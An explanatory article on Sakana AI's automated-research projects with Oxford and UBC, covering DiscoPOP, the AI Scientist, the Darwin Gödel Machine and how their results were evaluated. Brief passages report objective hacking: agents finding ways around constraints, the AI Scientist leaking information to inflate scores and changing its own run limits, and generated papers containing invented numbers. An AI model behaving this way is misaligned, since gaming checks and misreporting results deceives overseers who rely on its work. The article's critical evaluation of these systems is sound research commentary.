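# Sakana AI's research with Oxford's FLAIR group and Jeff Clune's lab

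## The partners and their shared research agenda

Between 2024 and 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI published several papers with Jakob Foerster's lab at Oxford and Jeff Clune's lab at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. The papers are about automating AI research. In each project, a foundation model (a large pretrained model, such as a language model, that can do many tasks) does work that machine learning researchers normally do themselves. In 2024, a language model came up with DiscoPOP, a loss function (the formula whose value training tries to minimize). The AI Scientist, which went through several versions up to 2026, runs experiments and writes entire research papers about them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, is a programming agent (a foundation model joined to code that lets it use tools and act over many steps) that repeatedly rewrites its own code.

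David Ha, Ren Ito and Llion Jones founded Sakana in July 2023. Ha had led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo, and Jones co-authored the paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Sakana lists Google, NVIDIA and Japan's largest banks among its investors. Besides doing research, it builds AI products for Japanese businesses and government. Foerster's group is the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR). Its relevant earlier work is in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Clune has been at UBC since 2021 and also belongs to the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. His CV lists positions at Uber AI Labs, OpenAI and DeepMind, and he co-authored a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme risks from AI.

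### Who wrote what, and who paid

The first project was DiscoPOP, which did not involve Clune. Its paper, *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan et al., 2024), had seven authors: Chris Lu, who listed both Sakana and FLAIR as affiliations; Foerster; Robert Tjarko Lange of Sakana; and four Cambridge researchers, including Mihaela van der Schaar. Sakana AI wrote later that year that this project, and the creativity its staff kept seeing in current models, had led them to ask whether models could automate the whole research process.

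That question led to the AI Scientist, the only one of the projects to involve all three partners. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists Chris Lu, Cong Lu and Lange as joint first authors and Foerster, Clune and Ha as joint advisers. The same three institutions produced the second version (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) and the *Nature* article, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has a shorter author list, drawn from Clune's lab and Sakana but not FLAIR.

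Lange is the only person on every paper. Chris Lu, of Oxford, worked on DiscoPOP and the AI Scientist. Cong Lu, of UBC, worked on the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both also listed Sakana on some of the papers, including the one in *Nature*, so their affiliations don't always distinguish them.

Author lists also don't show how unevenly people contributed. Yamada and colleagues published a breakdown for the second AI Scientist. Yamada wrote the core search code, Lange and Cong Lu built other large parts of the system, and Clune and Ha gave overall direction. Foerster's entry reads "advice, feedback, and writing", and Chris Lu's adds only that he helped start the project. FLAIR's role in that version was therefore mostly advisory.

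The papers' acknowledgements list two quite different sets of funders. For DiscoPOP, Microsoft gave cloud credits and the company GoodAI sponsored the training hardware. AstraZeneca funded one Cambridge author, Microsoft Research and a British research council funded another, and Sakana supported Chris Lu and Lange. The 2024 AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine had largely Canadian funding, from the Vector Institute, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs program and the research council NSERC, along with grants from Schmidt Futures and a private donor, Rafael Cosman. The AI Scientist's acknowledgements also include Open Philanthropy. Sakana is not listed as a funder of either of these two papers, although it employed some of their authors, so the acknowledgements can't cover all the funding for the work.

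### Learning the learning algorithm

FLAIR came to this work from meta-learning, which means using a learning process to improve the learning procedure itself. The clearest forerunner is a reinforcement learning paper from 2022. In reinforcement learning a policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Big adjustments are risky, so many algorithms penalise them. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, write the general form, known as mirror learning, as maximising

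$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\left[Q_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a)\right]-\mathfrak{D}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\mid s)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the old policy. The second term, $\mathfrak{D}$, is the "drift function", a penalty for how far the new policy has moved from the old one. If $\mathfrak{D}$ meets certain conditions (one is that its gradient is zero where the two policies are the same), the algorithm provably improves at every step and converges to the best possible return. The designer can choose any $\mathfrak{D}$ that meets these conditions. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, amounts to one hand-made choice.

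In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) used meta-learning to search for a drift function, studied the result, and then wrote their own compact formula based on what they had understood. That last step took human insight, because a learned function of this kind is hard to interpret. A language model that proposes loss functions as Python code removes much of this difficulty, since people can read the code directly. However, every candidate in the 2022 search came with mirror learning's guarantees, whereas DiscoPOP's search accepted any formula that passed basic software tests, and researchers had to train with a formula to find out whether it worked.

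(The 2022 algorithm also shortens to DPO. In the literature on language models DPO nearly always means direct preference optimization, an unrelated method from 2023 and the main rival that DiscoPOP had to beat.)

Lange was already working in this area. He co-authored the Jackson paper with Chris Lu and Foerster, and he and Lu had published in 2023 on using meta-learning to discover evolutionary algorithms.

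### Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms

Clune started with a larger goal, creating general AI. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes most machine learning as a "manual" path to that goal, in which researchers invent the building blocks one at a time and someone eventually assembles them. Clune listed dozens of these blocks and doubted that small teams publishing a few papers a year would ever assemble them. He proposed instead an AI-generating algorithm that would learn as much of the design as possible automatically. It would rest on three "pillars": meta-learning the network architectures, meta-learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which to learn. FLAIR's search for drift functions belongs under learning algorithms, so the two groups' research overlapped before they worked together.

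Clune gave two main reasons to expect success. The first was that learned components keep displacing hand-designed ones in machine learning. In computer vision, for example, researchers spent years crafting features by hand until learned ones overtook them around 2012. The second was that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, produced the human mind, so at least one intelligence-generating algorithm has worked.

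The evolution argument shows only that the approach is possible. It leaves open whether anyone could supply enough computation, and Clune himself called the amount that evolution needed "unfathomable". He thought his path was more likely to reach general AI first, but said he was highly uncertain. In 2019 he imagined an algorithm that would bootstrap itself from scratch. DiscoPOP, the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine avoid part of that computation by starting with models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including the machine learning literature, so their searches start from ideas that people have found sensible.

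### Why keep results that are not the best

Clune also contributed an alternative to the obvious way of organising a search, which is to keep the best solution so far, alter it, and replace it whenever the altered version scores higher. That method stops improving once no small change raises the score, even if a very different solution would score much higher.

In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) proposed MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps many solutions at once. The user first picks features that describe a solution apart from its quality, such as a walking robot's height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of those features into cells and stores the best solution found for each cell, called the "elite". A new candidate competes only with the elite in its own cell, so a tall, heavy, slow robot is kept until the algorithm finds a faster one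 of similar build. The search can branch again from any solution in the stored collection, called the archive.

An archived result that scores poorly may turn out to be a stepping stone to a better one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which grew out of years of work on recurrent networks and attention mechanisms. If researchers had kept only the best method at any given time, they might have discarded some of that work.

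The drawback of MAP-Elites is that it needs a great many evaluations, as Mouret (2018) notes in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, and the 2015 paper describes its performance data as preliminary. When a single evaluation means training a language model or sending an agent through a set of programming tasks, evaluating weak candidates uses a lot of compute. So the archive's value has to be tested case by case. Zhang and colleagues did so with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributes.

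### What "open-ended" means

The partners' papers often call this kind of search open-ended. The word is loose, but the Darwin Gödel Machine paper cites a precise version by a team at Google DeepMind. For Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and possible for that observer to learn from. Suppose the observer has watched the output up to time $t$ and formed a model of it, and let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting what the system will produce at a later time $T$. The output is novel if, for any $t$ and any later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

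$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that something harder to predict is always on its way. It is learnable if, for all $t < t' < T$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that having watched for longer always helps.

A television showing random static fails the test because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and then sees nothing new. A television that switches at random between unrelated channels also fails, because each channel is a surprise that the earlier ones don't help the observer predict. Open-endedness depends on the observer as well as the system. A machine that keeps designing aircraft is open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from the designs, and an alien superintelligence may find nothing new in them.

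An open-ended system can also stop producing novelty. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of generated tasks, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. The same could happen with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its main experiments ran for 80 rounds and tracked benchmark scores, and a rising score shows that the agents got better at the benchmark, not that the process would keep producing surprising results.

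### The loop the projects share

The three systems run the same basic loop. A model proposes something, code runs it, a scorer evaluates the outcome, and the outcome is used to make the next proposal.

| Project | What is varied | What scores it | What is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | The code of a loss function | A chat benchmark, graded by GPT-4, on which a model trained with that loss is tested | Earlier loss functions and their scores, in the proposing model's prompt |
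| AI Scientist | Research ideas, and the code of the experiments that test them | The system's own ratings of its ideas; a language model that compares experiments (second version); the Automated Reviewer, which scores finished papers | An archive of ideas, with review scores where available; in the second version, also a branching tree of experiments |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's own code | The share of programming tasks solved on a benchmark | Every new agent that runs and can still edit code |

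As the last column shows, the projects borrowed loosely from MAP-Elites, and none of them uses its grid of cells. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, since a low-scoring agent stays in the archive and always has some chance of becoming a parent. DiscoPOP keeps little more than a list of past attempts. Yamada and colleagues credit both Clune's 2019 paper and MAP-Elites as inspirations for their tree of experiments, but their system carries only the most promising experiment forward at the end of each stage.

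Part of the AI Scientist's loop was still a plan. In 2024, Lu, Lu and colleagues wrote that the system could "in principle" keep building on its own discoveries. Two years later, Clune said in the University of British Columbia's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) that "with additional research" the system could grow into whole communities of AI agents whose discoveries build on one another.

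The projects also differ in whether they improve the model or agent that proposes changes. GPT-4 proposed DiscoPOP's loss functions, but the search did not make it better at proposing them. Lu, Chan and colleagues suggested that future work might let the newly trained models write the code, and the first AI Scientist paper suggested a system that does research on its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine took a step in this direction, because the agent being tested also makes the next edit. But its foundation model stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive.

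### The partners in 2026

Clune co-founded the company Recursive in January 2026. His CV still lists the UBC professorship as current, and in July the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) described him as a Vector faculty member. He and Foerster published together again in *Hyperagents* (2026), whose authors also include Jenny Zhang, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, but nobody from Sakana's side of the earlier papers.

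When the *Nature* article came out in March, Sakana AI thanked Clune and Foerster for "their invaluable contributions". Later that year, the company set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, including its own ability to make further improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sakana's chief scientific adviser, is involved in the lab. He devised the original Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

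In its announcement of the lab, Sakana AI presents DiscoPOP, the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine as groundwork, crediting Oxford and Cambridge for DiscoPOP and UBC for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The lab plans to go well beyond those projects by having agents write and check the code of the foundation models they run on. Sakana hopes to do this on modest computing budgets by getting more out of each trial. It says two years of such work have already produced self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints. The self-modifications look like objective hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Sakana calls such failures "the central engineering problem" of the field and promises to publish the lab's negative results.

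## Benchmark tests of DiscoPOP, a training objective written by a language model

DiscoPOP is a loss function for preference optimization, a late stage of training in which a language model learns which of two answers people like better. Sakana AI saw this stage as a good first test of automated research because the methods for it often differ by only a few lines of code, which a language model can write.

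### Learning from pairs of answers

Each training example contains a prompt $q$, an answer $y_w$ that a rater preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The log-ratio difference

$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid q)}$$

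measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer. It starts at zero, because the two models start out identical. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, $\rho$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, researchers first train a reward model $r$ on the pairs, assuming that a rater prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_w)-r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. They then train the language model to maximize reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

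Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. The second step has a known exact solution, in which the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Solving this for $r$ shows that the difference in reward between the two answers is just $\beta\rho$. So DPO puts $\beta\rho$ into the formula for the rater's choice and trains the model to make the observed choices likely. Writing $x=\beta\rho$, the loss is

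$$f_{\text{DPO}}(x) = -\log\sigma(x) = \log(1+e^{-x})$$

This curve always slopes downward, so training always pushes towards the preferred answer, but more gently as $x$ grows. Another method, SLiC, uses $\max(0,1-x)$, which stops pushing once $x$ reaches 1. DiscoPOP came from a search for a better curve.

### How GPT-4 searched

Lu and colleagues first showed GPT-4 the code and scores of four known losses. GPT-4 had to reply with a "thought", a name and the code of a new loss. Unit tests checked that the code ran and returned output of the right shape. If the code failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. The researchers used each valid loss to train a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, which took about half an hour on eight GPUs. The trained model answered the 80 two-turn questions of a chat benchmark called MT-Bench, and GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10. The researchers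 added the average grade to the prompt for the next proposal.

They tried about 100 losses in this way. In the run they published in full, GPT-4's first four proposals scored 7.71, 7.52, 7.74 and 7.86, all below DPO's 7.89. GPT-4 misread some of these results, writing for example that the loss scoring 7.74 had slightly outperformed the DPO baseline. Sakana AI thought the "thought" output showed "an intelligent thought and composition process", which is hard to reconcile with that mistake.

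The scores helped, at least in a smaller trial on image classification. When the researchers withheld them, GPT-4 found worse loss functions and improved on them less often.

### A loss with a hump

GPT-4 named the winning function "log ratio modulated loss", and the researchers renamed it DiscoPOP. Its formula is

$$f(x) = \bigl(1-\sigma(x/\tau)\bigr)\log(1+e^{-x}) + \sigma(x/\tau)\,e^{-x},\qquad \tau=0.05$$

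The formula mixes DPO's loss with an exponential loss, $e^{-x}$. The weight shifts from nearly all on DPO's loss when $x$ is well below zero to nearly all on the exponential loss when $x$ is well above zero. The paper also includes a version with the sign of the first weight mistakenly reversed.

| $x$ | Weight on the exponential | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.12 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.847 |
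| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | 0.998 | 0.740 |

Both component losses fall as $x$ rises, but their mixture rises between a local minimum at $x\approx-0.119$ and a local maximum at $x\approx0.072$. This happens because the exponential loss is always higher than DPO's loss (at $x=0$ it is 1, against 0.693), so shifting weight onto it raises the total. The mixture is therefore non-convex, unlike the standard preference losses.

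Training starts at $x=0$, partway up the hump. Lu and colleagues describe the gradient there as negative, but their formula gives a slope of about +0.78. Because training lowers the loss, it first pushes the model towards the rejected answer in each pair. Beyond the peak, the push reverses and becomes stronger than DPO's, with a slope of about −0.73 at $x=0.3$ compared with −0.43 for DPO.

A model trained this way may still learn the right preferences because updates made for other examples move pairs past the peak. With $\beta=0.05$, the value used throughout the search, the peak is at $\rho\approx1.44$, which a pair reaches once the preferred answer has become about four times likelier relative to the rejected one. That is a small change for an answer of several hundred words, so an update made for other examples could easily produce it. This explanation is a guess. Lu and colleagues suggest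 that the hump may add useful randomness or act as a curriculum, but they didn't test either idea.

The researchers examined where pairs ended up in a task on movie reviews. About 92% lay beyond the peak, 6% below the valley and 1.35% in between. The two reviews in an in-between pair tended to be similarly positive, with an average gap of 0.98 on a sentiment score, against 3.9 for the other pairs. The researchers took this as evidence that the valley catches noisy or mislabelled examples. However, their averages for the two outer groups match the overall average only if the two rows of the table were swapped. With the rows corrected, pairs below the valley have an average gap of 1.14, close to the 0.98 for in-between pairs. Pairs that are hard to tell apart may just be slow to move in the right direction, whichever loss is used.

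The hump causes trouble at other values of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$ the peak moves out to $\rho\approx7.2$, so to get past it, the preferred answer must become more than a thousand times more likely relative to the rejected one. In the movie task, which called for positive reviews, a model trained at this setting got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and Lu and colleagues suspect it was caught in the valley. At $\beta=2.5$ and $\beta=5$ the hump is very narrow and steep, and the loss spiked before training failed with invalid numbers. The researchers think limiting the size of each update might prevent this.

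GPT-4 had been shown only $\beta=0.05$, and its original code had a related flaw. It computed the mixing weight from $\rho$ alone, so changing $\beta$ would have changed the shape of the curve. The researchers fixed this by adding $\tau$ to the published formula. The two versions are identical at $\beta=0.05$.

### What the benchmarks showed

After the search, the researchers tested the best losses on other tasks. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model to judge which of two answers to an instruction is better, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The summarization test compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-chosen ones, again with GPT-4 as judge. The table gives win rates in percent with their standard errors. "Official DPO" is an earlier Hugging Face model trained with the same DPO loss. PADLL and DBAQL are two other losses that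 GPT-4 wrote.

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval vs GPT-4 | Same, length-controlled | Length-controlled, vs starting model | Summaries vs human-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 63.34 ± 0.30 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| Official DPO | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | 59.88 ± 0.41 | not tested |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 65.18 ± 0.32 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
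| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 64.14 ± 0.28 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 54.40 ± 0.38 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |

DiscoPOP ranked sixth of the seven discovered losses that the paper lists for MT-Bench. It beat DPO by 0.028, a total of four or five points across 160 graded answers, and the paper gives no error bars for this benchmark. DBAQL scored highest on MT-Bench but below DPO on AlpacaEval. Its MT-Bench score may partly reflect luck, since chance usually inflates the highest of 100 noisy scores.

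On summarization, DiscoPOP scored slightly below DPO on three of four measures. The gap was smaller than the error on the two that have usable error bars. In the movie-review task, a small model, GPT-2, wrote the reviews and a sentiment classifier scored them. For $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.1, the model trained with DiscoPOP wrote more positive reviews than the one trained with DPO and drifted less from its starting point.

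### What "state of the art" meant

DiscoPOP matched or beat a few human-designed losses on most of the tests, mainly with one 7-billion-parameter model. On that basis, Sakana AI announced it as "state-of-the-art" across several held-out tasks, and repeated the phrase in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of its self-improvement lab. Even when trained with DiscoPOP, the 7-billion-parameter model lost to GPT-4 about 87% of the time.

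The headline comparison, 13.21% against 11.23%, is weak evidence. The two error ranges just touch, and the gap is about 1.4 times its standard error if the errors are independent. DiscoPOP's best result is the length-controlled comparison with the starting model, where it leads DPO by 1.8 points, about four standard errors. But these errors reflect only the limited number of test questions, not how much results would vary between training runs with the same loss. The two DPO models are 3.5 points apart on this measure, almost twice DiscoPOP's lead, even though the researchers' code is meant to reproduce the official model.

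The AI judges are another weak point. Lu and colleagues note that length-controlled AlpacaEval scores have a 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes. That supports using the scores to compare strong and weak models, but it doesn't establish that an AI judge can reliably separate two versions of the same model that are a point or two apart.

DiscoPOP's scores on the new tasks are probably a little inflated, because those tasks helped to select it. Lu and colleagues tested several losses on them, saw that PADLL and DiscoPOP did consistently well, and picked DiscoPOP for its performance and its "unconventional properties". A held-out test would have required choosing the loss first and then using tasks that had played no part in finding or selecting it. PADLL, which is DPO's loss scaled down, and scaled down further when $\rho$ is negative, did as well as DiscoPOP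 or better on most measures.

### DiscoGen

Foerster's group later built DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks for AI agents and enforces this separation (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*). In each task, an agent writes part of a learning algorithm, such as the loss function or optimizer. It can run experiments on one group of datasets, called meta-train. DiscoGen then tests the finished algorithm on different datasets, called meta-test, and creates the code for this test only after the agent has finished.

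A short configuration file defines each task, and the options multiply quickly. For a field with $m$ replaceable parts, $d$ datasets and $b$ versions of the codebase, the number of tasks is usually

$$N = 2\cdot 3\cdot b\,(2^m-1)\,(3^d-2^{d+1}+1)$$

The 2 is the number of starting points (an empty file or a working baseline), and the 3 is the number of goals (performance, energy use or speed). The agent must write at least one part, which gives $2^m-1$ choices. Each dataset can go into meta-train, meta-test or neither, and the last bracket excludes the cases where either group is empty. Language modelling, with $m=3$, $d=4$ and $b=2$, has 4,200 tasks. The total for all 14 fields is about 99 billion, but 98% of those come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, and many differ only in which datasets they use. None of the fields is preference optimization, so DiscoGen can't show whether DiscoPOP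 beats DPO.

Goldie and colleagues also selected a fixed set of tasks, DiscoBench, and tested three open-weight language models from 2025 on it. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 66% of attempts. Its Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head comparisons, as in chess) was 98 points below that of the standard human-written algorithms on the datasets the agents could see (meta-train) and 146 below on unseen datasets (meta-test). On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 146 means losing about 70% of comparisons. The wider gap on meta-test suggests that the agents had partly fitted their algorithms to the meta-train data. Stronger models have appeared since, so the ratings are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

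A second experiment used DiscoGen to improve an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the agent's instructions 30 times, based on the agent's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. In the fields used for this tuning, the meta-test rating rose with the number of tasks, from 965 to 978, 991 and 1,067. The meta-train ratings were 955, 1,063, 935 and 1,047, so selecting by these ratings would have favoured the instructions tuned on five tasks. In fields not used for tuning, the meta-test gain was smaller, from 983 to 1,024, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

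### Later work on preference losses

Foerster also worked on another search for preference losses, *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024). The team searched using simulated robots, where training takes little compute and the true reward is known. The losses they found beat every human-designed one on the robots. But the most flexible ones did poorly on language models, perhaps because they had overfitted to the robot task. The team then used what they had learned to design a loss by hand, and it had the highest raw win rate in all three of their language-model tests. They compared it with DPO and three other human-designed losses, but not with DiscoPOP.

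*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also leaves DiscoPOP out of its main comparison, which covers DPO and two newer methods. The paper's own method, starting from Llama 3 8B, reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.35% on AlpacaEval 2.0. DiscoPOP's 14.78% came from a different starting model, so the two win rates can't be used to judge which loss is better. By then much of the field's attention had moved elsewhere. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* compares the excitement over DPO variants in 2024 to that over reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026.

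*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites the losses found by Lu and colleagues as evidence that non-convex losses can work. It introduces SquaredPO, a new preference loss built from a non-convex function.

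## Peer review as a test of the AI Scientist

DiscoPOP was scored on benchmarks, but there is no equivalent test for a research paper. The AI Scientist's developers therefore used peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend accepting or rejecting it. They built a program to imitate reviewers, and in 2025 they sent three of the system's papers to human reviewers.

### From an idea to a paper

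The 2024 version starts from a code template, a human-written program that reproduces a simple training run, such as training a small language model on Shakespeare. People also supply one or two example ideas. The system then goes through four steps.

1. A language model proposes variations on the ideas in its archive, each with an experimental plan. It searches the Semantic Scholar database for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
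2. Aider, a coding assistant, edits the template and runs up to five experiments, one after another. If the code fails, Aider reads the error message and gets up to four more attempts. Each experiment can last two hours, and the system takes notes on the results.
3. Aider uses the notes to fill in a blank conference paper section by section, with up to 20 rounds of searching for work to cite.
4. The Automated Reviewer scores the finished paper and recommends acceptance or rejection.

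Lu and colleagues tried four language models on three templates, with about 50 ideas for each combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. On the template for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, it turned 51 ideas into 37 complete papers. Each paper cost about $10 to $15.

The team closely examined one of these papers, which proposed splitting a diffusion model's network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail. The main results matched the experiment logs, and the generated samples improved. But a coding mistake gave the detail branch little additional information. The paper also named the wrong type of GPU and described an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, although lower is better on that measure. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it worked.

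A common failure on the language-modelling template was objective hacking. The system's code leaked information about upcoming text to the model that was supposed to predict it, making its scores misleadingly good. The 2024 system also sometimes changed its own run limits.

### Working without a template

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system that works without the template. This version begins with a broad topic, writes something like a paper's abstract, and searches the literature while still forming the idea. It writes its own starting code and usually downloads public datasets.

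The system's experiments go through four stages: a basic working prototype, tuning of the training settings, the main experiments, and ablations. Each stage is a tree search in which every node holds one experiment's plan, code, results and plots. If the code crashes, or a model that can read images finds a fault in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it. Otherwise it can branch from the node to try an improvement. A language model picks the most promising working nodes to extend, and several nodes run in parallel. At the end of a stage, the best node becomes the root of the next tree. The system also repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary.

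In the workshop trial, the system could use up to 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, with up to an hour per node. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, GPT-4o gave feedback on results and figures, and a reasoning model such as o1 revised the write-up. The *Nature* article's methods section lists models released after the trial, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

### How good is the Automated Reviewer?

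The Automated Reviewer gives OpenAI's o4-mini the text of a paper and the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The model writes five separate reviews, then merges them into one in the role of the conference official who decides whether to accept the paper.

Lu and colleagues compared its recommendations with real decisions at ICLR, another leading conference. They looked separately at papers from 2025, because o4-mini could not have seen those decisions in training. Their human benchmark came from NeurIPS, which in 2021 sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees. The human figures in the table measure how closely one committee's decisions matched the other's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

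| Measure | Humans (NeurIPS 2021) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2017–2024) | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Rejected papers wrongly accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers wrongly rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

On the 2025 papers, the program and the human committees had the same balanced accuracy but tended to make opposite errors. Each committee rejected half the papers the other accepted, while the program accepted half the papers ICLR rejected. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 sample, so only about 56% of the papers the program recommended were ones ICLR had accepted.

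Sakana AI says the automated reviewer "matches human performance" and points to its higher F1 score, which combines the share of its acceptances that are correct with the share of accepted papers it finds. But F1 depends on the share of papers in the sample that deserve acceptance, which was only 27% in the NeurIPS sample. If the automated reviewer had the same error rates on that mix, its F1 would be about 0.51, barely above the human 0.49. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two sets of papers could explain the gap.

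The leniency came partly from the prompt's wording. In one of the team's tests, adding an instruction to reject when unsure cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% and raised plain accuracy from 0.65 to 0.74. But wrongful rejections rose from 15% to 41%, and balanced accuracy hardly changed. The team saw no meaningful improvement and kept the original prompt.

Taking five reviews evens out random variation, but all five come from the same model with the same prompt, so they are likely to miss the same problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. The Automated Reviewer also can't search the literature and doesn't see the code or experiment logs.

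### Do better models write better papers?

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to compare papers written with different language models. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores ($R^2=0.517$). Sakana AI calls this a "clear scaling law". Scores also rose with the number of experiments allowed in the tree search, from 4 to 32 nodes.

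The samples are small. Each template-free model's score averages six papers on three ideas, and each template-based score averages three papers. In the compute comparison, each point has 30 scores, from five reviews of each of six papers. Repeated reviews of one paper are little help in predicting how the next would turn out, so error bars based on all 30 scores are probably too narrow. The average scores in that comparison stayed between roughly 3 and 4 out of 10, where 4 means "borderline reject" at a main conference.

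Scores could rise without better research if the reviewer's leniency depends on something that also changes with newer models, such as fluent writing. A paper could then score higher because its mistakes are harder to spot. Leniency applied equally to every paper would not produce a rising trend by itself. The validation on ICLR papers can't rule out this bias, because people presumably wrote most of them, and polished writing may be a better sign of sound work from a human author than from a language model. The trend is good evidence that newer models write papers that o4-mini scores higher. To show that the research itself improves, someone would need to check the code and results behind papers from several generations of models.

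### An outside test of the 2024 version

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran such checks on the template-based version, using GPT-4o. They asked the system for ways to make recommender systems use less energy. A computer science undergraduate wrote the template, which trained a simple recommendation algorithm on one small dataset of film ratings. The team supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more.

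The system labelled all twelve ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment was meant to compare several settings of a method but kept the setting fixed at 2. Another paper presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a success, although memory use had gone up. The median paper cited five works.

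Beel and colleagues compared the AI Scientist's output to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that each paper took about $6 and 3.5 hours of human work, and called the system a significant step towards automated research.

They also gave its reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which had been accepted at conferences. It rejected nine and accepted one that the human reviewers had rejected. The language model probably explains why the reviewer was harsh here but lenient in the *Nature* article. When Lu and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the reviewer, it wrongly rejected 88% of accepted papers and wrongly accepted only 3% of rejected ones. They chose o4-mini for the final version.

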